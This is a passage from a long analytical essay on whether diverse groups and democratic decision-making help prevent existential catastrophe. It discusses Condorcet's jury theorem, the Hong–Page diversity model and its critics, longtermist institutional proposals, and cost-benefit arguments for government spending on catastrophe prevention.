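the same as in the table. Eleven of these voters do almost as well as eleven independent ones, with a correct majority 74 per cent of the time instead of 75. But a million of them are right only about 80 per cent of the time, because the majority goes wrong whenever the report is misleading. Adding more voters can't correct a report they have all read.

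Copying has a similar effect. Suppose each voter would be right 60 per cent of the time alone, but copies a famous commentator one time in five, and the commentator is also right 60 per cent of the time. When the commentator is wrong, only $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48$ per cent of the voters get the answer right, so the majority of a large electorate is wrong too. The majority vote is then no more reliable than the commentator, even with millions of voters.

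Experts have this problem too. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in many expert panels, and arguably in every courtroom, people judge from one shared body of evidence. Discussion before the vote gives each person more evidence but also makes their evidence more alike.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have a more cautious version of the theorem that allows for all this. They assume that voters face helpful evidence at least as often as equally misleading evidence. Larger groups are still more reliable, but only up to a limit set by how often the evidence points the right way. This version seems to describe an actual electorate much better than Condorcet's, and it makes the quality of the evidence at least as important as the number of voters.

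### Hong and Page's model

Condorcet's voters choose between two given options. Hong and Page studied how groups find good options in the first place. Their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) presents a computer simulation and a theorem.

The simulation has 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value, and the problem is to find the highest value. Each problem solver is a simple search rule made up of an ordered list of three different whole numbers from 1 to 20, so there are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ possible solvers.

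The solver (3, 7, 12), starting at point 100, first looks 3 points ahead, at 103. If 103 has a higher value, it moves there and then looks 7 points further on, at 110. If not, it stays at 100 and looks at 107. It keeps cycling through its three numbers and stops when all three fail in a row. Its ability is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 possible starts.

Hong and Page formed one team from the ten solvers with the highest averages and another from ten picked at random. The members of a team took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until none could find a higher value. The random team did better. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, the same was true on average for teams of 20 and even 40. Hong and Page argued that this happened because the best solvers in a large pool tend to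 be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson later reran the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She reproduced the result and listed the members of two teams, one made up of the ten best solvers and the other chosen at random. Three of the best solvers used the step lengths 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and two others used 4, 12 and 13. Together, the ten best used only ten of the twenty possible step lengths, while the random team used nineteen.

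A team gets stuck only at a point that is higher than every point its steps can reach. When the values are random, the chance that a point is higher than $m$ others is $1/(m+1)$. The expected number of places where each team could get stuck is therefore

$$\frac{2000}{10+1} \approx 182 \quad \text{for the best team and} \quad \frac{2000}{19+1} = 100 \quad \text{for the random team.}$$

A random ten-member team uses about sixteen step lengths on average, slightly fewer than Thompson's sample, but even sixteen step lengths leave far fewer traps than ten.

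The theorem concerns a more abstract pool of solvers. It needs these conditions:

- Everyone agrees on how good each option is.
- No solver ever makes things worse, and going over the same problem twice gains him nothing.
- Every solver sometimes fails to find the best option.
- Wherever the group is short of the best option, somebody in the pool can move it on.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

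Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with only two people, here called Ana and Ben. There are four options, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Ana can move from 1/4 to 1/2 and from 3/4 to 1, but she gets stuck at 1/2. Ben can only move from 1/2 to 3/4. If each starts from a random option, Ana averages 3/4 and Ben 11/16, so Ana is the better solver. But if they start together from 1/4, Ana reaches 1/2, Ben takes it to 3/4 and Ana finishes at 1, whereas ten copies of Ana would get stuck at 1/2.

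Hong and Page then imagined drawing solvers at random from such a pool, with unlimited copies of each. They proved that a large enough random team will outperform a same-sized team of the best individuals from a much bigger draw.

### Landemore's step to democracy

Landemore's argument is roughly that groups whose members think differently solve problems better than groups of more able people who think alike. She holds that nobody can pick the right experts in advance, because nobody can predict which problems a country will face, and that including everyone on equal terms brings in as many ways of thinking as possible. She concludes that inclusive deliberation followed by a majority vote will tend to produce better decisions than rule by a few, however clever they are. She has said that a random group of people who think differently can do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Her proposals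 include replacing elected representatives with people chosen by lot.

Her second step is good, and it doesn't depend on Hong and Page. A cabinet of economists would be a poor choice for a country that turned out to need epidemiologists. But her conclusion includes majority voting, and Hong and Page's model has no voting. The team stops when no member can improve on the current answer, so it always ends in agreement. The case for majority voting needs another basis, such as Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that voters are right more often than not.

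The third step also assumes that adding people adds useful ways of thinking. This assumption is harmless in the model, where an extra solver never makes anything worse, but an extra member of an actual assembly may persuade others of something false.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

Thompson thinks the theorem is trivial. Its conditions already guarantee that the whole pool working together always finds the best option, and that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't. It follows immediately that the pool beats the best solver.

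She explains the rest of the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers, of whom number one is the best. Fifty throws choose the random team. That team will almost certainly include every solver at least once, so it is the whole pool, including the best solver. The other team is the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws. They will all be copies of number one, and by assumption fifty copies do no better than one.

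Page told employers choosing two hundred people from thousands of applicants to keep the theorem in mind, and said it was as certainly true as 1 + 1 = 2. But an employer with only six applicants can't form a group of fifty. People in a group of fifty would also divide up the work, whereas ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall.

The theorem was also false as Hong and Page first stated it. If two options are equally good, a solver can swap one for the other without improving anything, and the group can get stuck. Thompson gave an example of this and showed that the proof works if no two options have the same value. That repair is minor, and the more important objection is that the theorem's conditions already build in its conclusion.

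Romaniega supports that objection with a theorem of his own. He allows solvers to disagree and block each other, and finds that an able team with limited diversity beats a fully diverse team with slightly less ability. He uses the theorem to show that somebody who chooses the assumptions can get either result. He doesn't claim that it describes society any better than theirs.

Hong and Page's defenders can answer that every valid proof only draws out what is in its premises. A simple result can still be worth knowing, and plenty of managers have hired ten people with the same degree without noticing that they would all get stuck in the same places. But on that defence, the theorem only reminds us that this can happen and gives no evidence about how often it does.

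Thompson's objections to the simulation are less convincing. She is right that it doesn't illustrate the theorem, because the solvers as a group can get stuck. For example, nobody can leave the second-highest point unless the highest is among the next twenty points, and the chance of that is about 1 per cent. She also argues that the random team won because it was random, since computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve a search. To test this, she built teams with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

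Daniel Kuehn replied to Thompson in 2017 and Daniel Singer in 2019. Singer argued that diversity does explain the result, and that people need to be clearer about what they mean by diversity. The measure Thompson used supports him, because it compares two solvers number by number, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they take the same steps. A team of ten can reach the maximum diversity score of 135 with only ten step lengths, while her ten best solvers scored 120 with at least that many. Her test is therefore good evidence against the measure, but weak evidence against the idea that a team benefits from having more kinds of step.

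The simulation seems to show that a group of weaker searchers can beat stronger ones by searching more widely. This matters outside the simulation only to the extent that real problems resemble a search through 2,000 random numbers.

### Easier and harder problems

The "best" solvers in Hong and Page's original simulation probably don't resemble real experts much. Every value in the simulation is random, so a point's neighbours provide no information about it, and there is little reason to expect a solver that did very well on one set of numbers to do well on the next. The "best" solvers are therefore mostly lucky, whereas an expert's past success makes success on new problems more likely.

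Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues tested this in 2019 by varying how random the landscape was. On smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values, skill carries over from one problem to another and teams of the best can beat random teams. They warned against overgeneralizing from the original result. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* similarly finds that random groups tend to be more varied than expert groups when the landscape is irregular enough and there are many ways to search it. If there are only a few sensible methods, a random group may not be much more varied than an expert one.

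How a team works together also matters. Hong and Page's solvers take turns, but people can also work separately and then pick the best answer. Yahosseini and Moussaïd tested both arrangements in simulations and with human participants in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (2020), and found that the better one depended on the individuals' skill and the problem's complexity.

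*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reaches the most damaging conclusion, because it replicates Hong and Page's own models. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. Cremer and Kemp, however, wrote that Hong and Page had demonstrated that diversity increases accuracy more than improving individuals does. That claim is too strong even for the 2004 paper, in which solvers search for good options and don't predict anything.

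In studies of actual groups, the results depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Existential risk studies includes both kinds of task. A diverse group is suited to estimating how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2050, but checking whether a genetic change would make a virus spread through the air is mainly a job for virologists.

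### Whether the conditions hold for existential risk

The problem solvers in Hong and Page's model know at once whether a step has improved their solution, but people trying to prevent human extinction do not. If a country bans a type of virus research and no pandemic follows, the ban may have saved everyone or made no difference. *The more the merrier?* concludes that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right, and much of existential risk research deals with such problems.

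The lack of feedback also makes it hard to defend democracy by pointing to its results. Fabienne Peter imagines a town that wants to know whether a planned bridge would be stable. A vote is pointless if the town engineer knows the answer, and if nobody knows, it is unclear how anyone could show that voting tends to get such questions right.

A defender of democracy could test groups of citizens on questions whose answers will later be known, and trust them on other questions if they did well. This could work for forecasts of disease outbreaks or laboratory accidents. It is much less convincing for extinction, because skill at predicting common events may not carry over to something that has never happened. Experts can't prove their skill at predicting extinction either. The lack of feedback therefore weakens the claim that democracy has the best chance of being right, but it doesn't show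 that anyone else has a better one.

Ordinary people's lack of specialist knowledge is more of a problem for democracy. The model assumes that no solver makes things worse, but a panel that rejected a safe vaccine because of a rumour would do so. Page's advice to employers applied only when all the applicants were smart. Still, a problem can require more than specialist knowledge. A plan to contain a pandemic depends on whether people will stay at home when they have rent to pay, and a cleaner with three jobs may know more about that than a virologist.

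Estimates of risk need different mathematics, because forecasters usually average their numbers instead of improving each other's answers in turn. Page's "Diversity Prediction Theorem", which Romaniega also discusses, applies here. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the individual estimates and $c$ their average. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2.$$

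The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the estimates, so by this measure the group can't do worse than its average member. A wider spread doesn't always make the group more accurate, because changing the spread usually changes the individual errors too. Suppose the true figure is 10 per cent and two people guess 6 and 14. Their average is right. If the second guess is 50 instead, the estimates are far more diverse, but the average is 28, which is worse than the first person's guess. Inviting people with unusual opinions improves an average only if their errors tend to cancel out other people's.

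Shared evidence probably weakens group judgement more on existential risk than on most subjects. Nobody can run independent trials of a nuclear winter, so everyone relies on the same few climate models. The public may know about rogue AI mainly from the same films and headlines, while researchers have read the same few books and may depend on the same donors. A survey of a million people, or of fifty researchers from one city, may therefore collect far fewer independent judgements than it has respondents.

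The most serious mismatch is over values. Hong and Page's solvers all rank the options in the same way. If one solver instead preferred a stable world without new technology and another preferred a riskier world in which people might settle other planets, they would keep undoing each other's steps forever. Condorcet's theorem likewise applies only to questions with a correct answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can be a standard the society has already agreed on, and needn't be a moral truth independent of people. A country that had agreed to minimise deaths over the next fifty years could reasonably treat its choice of policy as a question with a right answer. But people disagree about whether the billion quiet years that Cremer and Kemp describe would be a catastrophe, so voting can't reveal an agreed answer. The public may still have the best claim to settle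 such a question on grounds of equality rather than accuracy.

### Varied researchers and public votes

Cremer and Kemp use the same results to argue for a more varied field and for democratic decisions, but the results support the first argument much better. Researchers work somewhat like Hong and Page's solvers. They start from each other's papers, they mostly know enough to recognise an improvement, and one person with a new method can get everyone else unstuck. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gain to combining different tools, which can achieve more together than separately. A field led by moral philosophers would probably learn something from historians of famine and engineers who repair power grids.

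This is an argument for different methods, and only indirectly for different backgrounds. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that diversity in the 2004 paper meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience. Someone who grew up in Dhaka may notice dangers that someone from Oxford would miss. But if they have the same doctorate and use the same methods, the model gives no reason to expect much from hiring both, though fairness might still be a reason to do so.

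A field may stay more varied if people with similar knowledge work together than if everyone mixes. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups whose members differed in ability or in knowledge. People with different abilities did best when they worked together. Keeping people with similar knowledge together worked better in the long run, because it preserved differences between the groups. If this applies to existential risk research, a separate school in Nairobi or São Paulo with its own ideas might add more than bringing its members to Oxford would.

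The case for public votes is weaker because it depends on most voters being right, and because a citizens' assembly has a different kind of diversity from the groups in Hong and Page's model. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* uses that model as an example of egalitarian diversity, in which different types are present in roughly equal numbers, and distinguishes this from representative diversity, in which a group resembles some larger population. An assembly chosen by lot is meant to be representative, so if 95 per cent of a country think about a problem in the same way, about 95 of every 100 members will too.

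Landemore's point about unpredictable problems also matters less when the organisers know the topic in advance. A parliament has to deal with whatever happens, but an assembly on engineered viruses could include a virologist, a nurse, a hospital planner and someone who lives next to a laboratory. Under Hong and Page's model, this mixed group would be a better choice than ordinary citizens alone or virologists alone, because adding a solver can help and never does harm.

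Voting can then waste the benefit of variety. In the model, one solver with a useful step is enough, because everyone else recognises the improvement and accepts it. Under majority rule, the 95 members who think alike can outvote the five who have noticed something. If the five persuade enough of the others before the vote, the assembly will benefit from their different way of thinking, but because of the discussion rather than the voting.

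## Arguments since 2022 about democracy and human survival

Since 2022 the focus of the argument has shifted from researchers to governments. Scholars now mostly ask whether a state can guard against human extinction while staying democratic, and whether democracies are good at preventing extinction.

### Climate extremes and emergency politics

In 2022 Kemp and several climate scientists called for more research on catastrophic warming in a paper, "Climate Endgame". The legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig answered with a letter about planning for such extremes. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accepted much of the letter but objected to developing policy undemocratically, especially policy that might force people to move.

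They argue that large technocratic schemes often backfire and that deliberation already makes room for experts. They also say that deliberation appears to improve judgement, but they cite Landemore for this, and her argument has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Their best point is that the hard questions are partly about values. If a government clears a village before the sea floods it, a hydrologist can estimate when the water will come but can't settle whether the villagers should be free to stay and take the risk. The theories of equality apply directly here, because the government is coercing people.

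Kemp and colleagues also concede in their reply that the IPCC is slow and that its consensus rule tends to produce the lowest common denominator. That is a serious defect in a body that would study worst cases. They still want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, because few other bodies have as much legitimacy, credibility and experience. They would welcome other assessments alongside it, but they are evidently willing to risk some loss of accuracy for legitimacy.

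They also warn that governments misuse emergency powers, and mention the Roman Republic's slide into empire, though one ancient state is thin evidence. Their practical advice is better. They recommend studying disasters before they happen, so that governments can prepare openly and don't have to improvise with sweeping powers.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry about emergency politics on a planetary scale. They are responding to Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, who proposed in 2020 that governments treat humanity's survival as a security problem. (Sears calls this "existential security", a term that Ord uses differently.) Sears drew on securitisation theory, which describes how leaders justify exceptional measures by declaring that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. If others accept the claim, the government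 can do things that ordinary politics would rule out.

Sears puts humanity in the place of the state, and Hobson and Corry point out that somebody then has to speak for humanity. People have often used violence in its name while treating others as savages outside it. Sears also replaces threats with risks. The emergency caused by a threat, such as an army at the border, ends when the army leaves, but a risk is only a condition that makes harm possible, so measures against it need never end. If the danger is that somebody could build a deadly virus, everyone with a laboratory is a permanent suspect. Hobson and Corry's main example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", and they fear that "a global security elite" would run such measures from already powerful countries.

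Hobson and Corry are warning about where a way of thinking could lead. They name no government that has taken exceptional powers to save the species, and they consider Sears's work useful. Their point about "humanity" also matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. Talk of humanity could hide the fact that a famine after a regional war would hit only some countries, but extinction would affect everyone.

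Lewis-Jones (2025) defends a security approach to nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. He argues that the threat of nuclear war already puts humanity in an objective state of emergency, and that the liberal international order has prioritized maintaining the nuclear order. If he is right, avoiding the language of emergency doesn't keep anyone safe, because thousands of warheads already exist under ordinary politics, and few citizens have ever had a chance to vote on them.

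### The Substitution Test

Some longtermists want to change institutions rather than declare an emergency. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) defines "institutional longtermism" as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority when building or shaping institutions. Barrett and Schmidt have since argued that this view is compatible with democracy. Gregory and Maheshwari reply in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is not.

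They argue that longtermist institutions would have to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, base their authority on expertise, be protected from popular pressure, and put future people's interests ahead of present people's. Without these features, voters in a recession might close a pandemic programme meant to run for decades.

Gregory and Maheshwari describe four ways in which democracy organises power over time. In their "Substitution Test", they replace each one with its longtermist counterpart and ask whether the result is still a democracy.

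| What democracy has now | What replaces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Periodicity: officials must regularly return to the voters | Permanence | A Future Generations Council whose members may serve for life |
| Reversibility: later majorities can undo earlier decisions | Irreversibility | AI safety rules that only a 90 per cent majority can change |
| Contemporaneity: officials answer to the people living under their decisions | Priority for future people, and insulation from present ones | Boards that can overrule today's majority on behalf of future people |
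| Openness: the future stays undecided | Goals that experts set and then lock in | A panel of AI experts with binding authority over technology policy |

A country that made all four changes could still hold elections, but the winners would control little that mattered. Gregory and Maheshwari conclude that it would no longer be a democracy. They allow that giving up democracy might be worth it if the stakes are high enough, but they object to claiming that nobody has to give anything up. They don't object to ordinary long-term planning.

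Gregory and Maheshwari are surely right about the country in the table, but it is less clear that longtermists have to build it. Barrett and Schmidt's definition makes the long-term future a key priority, which leaves room for others. Gregory and Maheshwari say that even moderate longtermism leads to all five features, but their argument depends on adding up the interests of quadrillions of future people until these far outweigh everyone else's. A moderate longtermist can refuse to treat that sum as decisive. A parliament could fund a pandemic agency for ten years at a time, require it to publish its reasons, and then renew it or close it. Voters would sometimes close a good agency, but a moderate longtermist could accept that for the sake of self-government.

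The argument from expertise has a similar gap. Gregory and Maheshwari report that Schmidt and Barrett think the distant future is too uncertain for anyone to have real expertise about it. Gregory and Maheshwari answer that a specialist in AI safety still understands the risks better than the average legislator. That seems right, but it only supports hiring the specialist as an adviser. Inferring that the specialist should have binding authority would commit what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, and longtermists can care about the future without making that inference.

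Reversibility also gives democrats a reason to care about extinction, which is the least reversible outcome and would prevent all later elections. Longtermists, in turn, have a reason to be wary of making decisions permanent, since they can't know what people in the year 3000 will want. Both sides could therefore favour institutions that keep humanity alive and leave as much as possible for later generations to decide.

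Gregory and Maheshwari don't say how much substitution is too much. They acknowledge that supreme courts and central banks already have some independence from voters, but argue that multiplying such bodies causes trouble. Most people call the United States a democracy, even though amending its Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block a change that the other thirty-seven want. The test is more useful for comparing particular proposals. The Welsh Future Generations Commissioner, who only advises, replaces none of the four features, while a council with lifetime members and a veto replaces at least two.

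### Whether justice requires an equal vote

Gregory and Maheshwari leave open whether survival might be worth some loss of democracy. In their 2024 journal article *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that justice itself may permit this trade. Surprisingly, they start from Rawls, who thought that justice requires democracy.

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. In this "original position", the parties don't know their class, their religion or their generation, but they do know general facts about politics and psychology. Rawls thought they would insist on equal basic liberties, including an equal vote and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons argue against the equal vote as follows:

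1. The parties must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
2. No generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that made its own destruction more likely, so the parties would care greatly about existential risk.
3. Voters are often ignorant and irrational about politics, and democracies neglect the long term.
4. It is therefore doubtful whether democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible, and nobody knows which system would.
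5. The parties therefore have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

The argument doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. Porter and Gibbons argue that an existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's ability to exercise what Rawls called the two moral powers: a sense of justice and an idea of what makes a life good. They also think the parties would worry about existential risk even if they ignored later generations. Even if Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century were ten times too high, the risk would still be one in sixty.

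The third step draws on a familiar account of voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains little from studying policy or giving up comfortable mistakes, and he may lose friends if he changes his mind. Politicians gain from benefits that voters notice before the next election, while some of the harm falls on people too young to vote or not yet born. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man at a racetrack who sees one horse hobble past with three legs in casts. The horses he hasn't seen may be in worse shape, but he has a reason not to bet everything on that one.

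The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a racegoer knows that most racehorses are healthy. In politics, most of the alternatives people have tried are authoritarian governments. Porter and Gibbons don't deny that democracies outperform those, and they place their hopes in systems that hardly anyone has tried.

Porter and Gibbons call their alternative "political experimentalism". Societies could try some undemocratic systems, provided that these kept the rest of Rawls's principles, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Any political inequality would also have to benefit everyone, including the people with less power. They mention epistocracy, legislatures chosen by lot, and mixtures of systems.

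They say the parties have "significant" reason to drop the requirement, but not that this reason outweighs all the others. In particular, they don't weigh it against Rawls's argument that an equal vote supports citizens' self-respect. They also don't say which system would minimise existential risk, and they don't rule out that democracy would.

Part of the disagreement with Cremer and Kemp turns out to be about words. Porter and Gibbons define a democracy as roughly any system with equal and universal suffrage, so on their definition government by randomly selected citizens isn't one. For Landemore, selection by lot can be more democratic than elections. Somebody who shared her view could welcome a good part of the experiment that Porter and Gibbons describe as undemocratic. (Whether the critics' own principles oblige them to take the rest of the argument seriously is a matter for a later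 section.)

An obvious reply is to reform democracy instead. Porter and Gibbons consider constitutional protection for future generations, ombudsmen, youth quotas, extra voting weight for the young, and legislative chambers chosen by lot or given a mandate to represent the future. They object that a law requiring ignorant voters to think ahead may produce only ignorant long-term policy. Youth quotas and weighted votes also violate political equality, so a defender of equal votes can't use them. They think chambers chosen by lot are the most promising, because members would have time to hear experts and deliberate. But they suspect that a chamber that screened out especially ignorant citizens might do better still.

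The argument, if it works, extends beyond democracy. It is doubtful that freedom of speech always minimises existential risk, since somebody could publish instructions for making a virus, so the parties would also have some reason not to require free speech. Porter and Gibbons accept that other parts of Rawls's theory may need revising too. Readers who find that unacceptable will conclude that "it might not minimise existential risk" is too weak an objection to count for much against a basic liberty.

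An experiment that went wrong would also be hard to end. People who had given up their votes could not dismiss a bad government at the next election, and would need the consent of those who had kept theirs to end the experiment. The rights that Porter and Gibbons want to preserve would depend on the same group's goodwill, or on courts strong enough to resist that group. Porter and Gibbons count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe, so an experiment that made power harder to take back could increase one of the risks it was supposed to reduce. Much would depend on the experiments' scope, time limits and criteria for success, which they leave to others.

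### What citizens would pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, look for a policy that existing democracies could adopt. They want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, but they think the usual longtermist argument, which appeals to enormous numbers of future people, "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government couldn't adopt and sustain it.

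They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. American agencies estimate how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. These estimates come mostly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay \$700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay \$7 million to prevent an average of one death, and that total is called the "value of a statistical life". The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is \$11.8 million, and \$7 million is the bottom of its range.

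For the risks, Shulman and Thornley mostly use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 0.17,$$

or about 1.85 per cent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population below nine billion. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

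They next consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than \$400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, that would save on average about

$$0.001 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 330{,}000{,}000 \approx 180{,}000$$

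lives. At \$7 million each, the benefit is about \$1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves \$646 billion, which is still well above the cost. Per American, the package would cost about \$1,200 and be worth about \$1,960. Around 80 per cent of the benefit would go to people already alive, so the case doesn't need future generations at all.

Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious and think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. If the cut were that large, the benefits would be more than twenty times the costs, using the Department's main value for a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

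Their argument depends on how much the package would reduce the risk, and they give little support for their figure of 0.1 points. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit present evidence, and say that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. This restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. On their most cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. If the true risk were a tenth of what they assume, the package would have to remove about a third of it to pay for itself.

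The method is also only partly democratic. The public's choices determine what a reduction in risk is worth, but a few specialists, chiefly Ord, estimate how large the risk is. The method also doesn't require the public to deliberate. A roofer's wages may reveal how he values the risk of a fall, but he has never had to think about what he would pay to prevent a nuclear winter. Willingness to pay also depends on income. American agencies reduce this effect by using an average value for everyone, but under the same method a poor country's government would spend far less on the same danger.

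Shulman and Thornley leave some room for concern about future people. Citizens may be willing to pay for refuges that would help a few survivors start again, even though the refuges would do little for people alive now. If Americans would contribute an average of \$5 a year each, the government could spend \$1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more, but should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

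Some longtermists deny that their view demands too much. Someone can believe that future people matter as much as present ones and still think there are limits to what a government may force anyone to sacrifice, just as most people who value foreigners' lives equally don't want to give away most of their country's income. Ord's suggestions in *The Precipice* were modest. He wanted the world to raise its spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001 per cent of its income, and perhaps to aim for 1 per cent in the longer term. This is a good defence of longtermists, but unlike cost-benefit analysis, it doesn't give a finance minister a rule for deciding when to stop.

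It is also hard to believe that every policy that fails a cost-benefit test is undemocratic. Suppose a government spends \$10 million on a safety rule that saves a tenth of a life on average. That is \$100 million per life, more than eight times the Department's main figure, but voters tolerate plenty of rules like it. They would be unlikely to tolerate halving everyone's income to reduce existential risk by one in a million. Shulman and Thornley's limit is therefore most convincing for policies with a very large total cost. On less expensive policies, elected governments can spend more than the analysis recommends, and voters can remove them if they object.

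### Famine, war and emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp expect democracy to work as a safeguard, while Porter and Gibbons doubt that it is the best one available, so the record of actual democracies matters to both arguments. Porter and Gibbons grant that today's democracies are richer than other states and less prone to famine. The claim about famine comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that rulers seldom go hungry themselves, but elections, opposition parties and a free press give them a reason to prevent famine.

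That incentive works well when people can see the disaster coming and the survivors can vote afterwards. A virus that killed everyone would leave no voters to punish the government, and newspapers would have no visible harm to report until it escaped. Sen contrasted India's success in avoiding major famines since independence with its failure to end everyday hunger. Everyday hunger attracts less attention than famine, and most existential risks attract even less.

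Democracies also rarely fight each other. Porter and Gibbons report that many scholars attribute this to broadly liberal institutions rather than democratic ones. If those scholars are right, a liberal state without equal votes might be just as peaceful. The two explanations are hard to separate because countries with liberal institutions usually hold free elections too. Peace between democracies also offers little protection when one side isn't a democracy. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, an elected president faced a one-party state, and the United States, the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war, was a democracy when it did so.

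Climate policy is a closer comparison, because the harm is global and much of it lies in the future. Porter and Gibbons cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who argues that democracies do better than autocracies only, if at all, on environmental problems that are local and technically easy to solve. Existential risks are usually neither. But this doesn't show that democracies do worse than autocracies on hard problems. Porter and Gibbons also blame voters' ignorance for democracies' poor response to Covid-19, but they add that most other states would have been terribly unprepared for a much deadlier disease too.

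The best evidence on emergency powers in this dispute is still the study of natural disasters that Cremer and Kemp cited in 2021. It suggests that these powers may increase deaths, perhaps because officials who face no scrutiny can hide their mistakes. But countries with weak institutions may both give their leaders broader powers and lose more people in a disaster, and controlling for the size of the disaster doesn't rule this out. Floods and earthquakes are also local, so help can arrive from elsewhere. The study is a reason to put time limits and legislative checks on emergency powers, but it is a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a disaster that struck every country at once.

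Humanity's survival so far doesn't reveal much about which system is safer. Suppose that one political system would leave the world with a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and another with 0.2 per cent. Over eighty years, roughly the age of nuclear weapons, the chances of survival would be

$$0.999^{80} \approx 0.92 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.998^{80} \approx 0.85.$$

The second system is twice as dangerous, but humanity is only about 8 per cent more likely to survive eighty years under the first. Someone who knew only that humanity had survived could hardly tell which system it had lived under.

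Political experiments have the same problem, and it is worse for extinction because extinction affects every country. A country with a new constitution can compare its schools with its neighbour's, but a better constitution won't save it if a virus escapes from the neighbour's laboratory and kills everyone. Porter and Gibbons accept that nobody can test political systems against extinction directly, and suggest looking at how well each one promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. Researchers could check, for example, whether a government keeps inspecting its laboratories after press coverage stops, or replaces its stock of masks before they expire. The record on famine suggests that democracies would respond well once people were dying and the press had noticed, but it gives much less reason to expect them to keep inspecting laboratories after thirty years without an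 accident.

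## What surveys and citizens' assemblies show

Cremer and Kemp claim that few people share the values behind existential risk research, and that ordinary citizens would block its most dangerous proposals. Halstead guessed that a random group of citizens would spend less than donors do on reducing risks from AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. Researchers have now tested parts of these claims, mostly through surveys that people answer in minutes and much less often with citizens who had weeks to think.

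### How bad people think extinction would be

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends humanity's future, and he predicted that most people would disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80 or 100 per cent of people, to make recovery from the smaller one more plausible.

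People who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which gap was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted extinction as "uniquely bad" for those who chose the gap between 80 and 100 per cent. Each person saw one of five versions:

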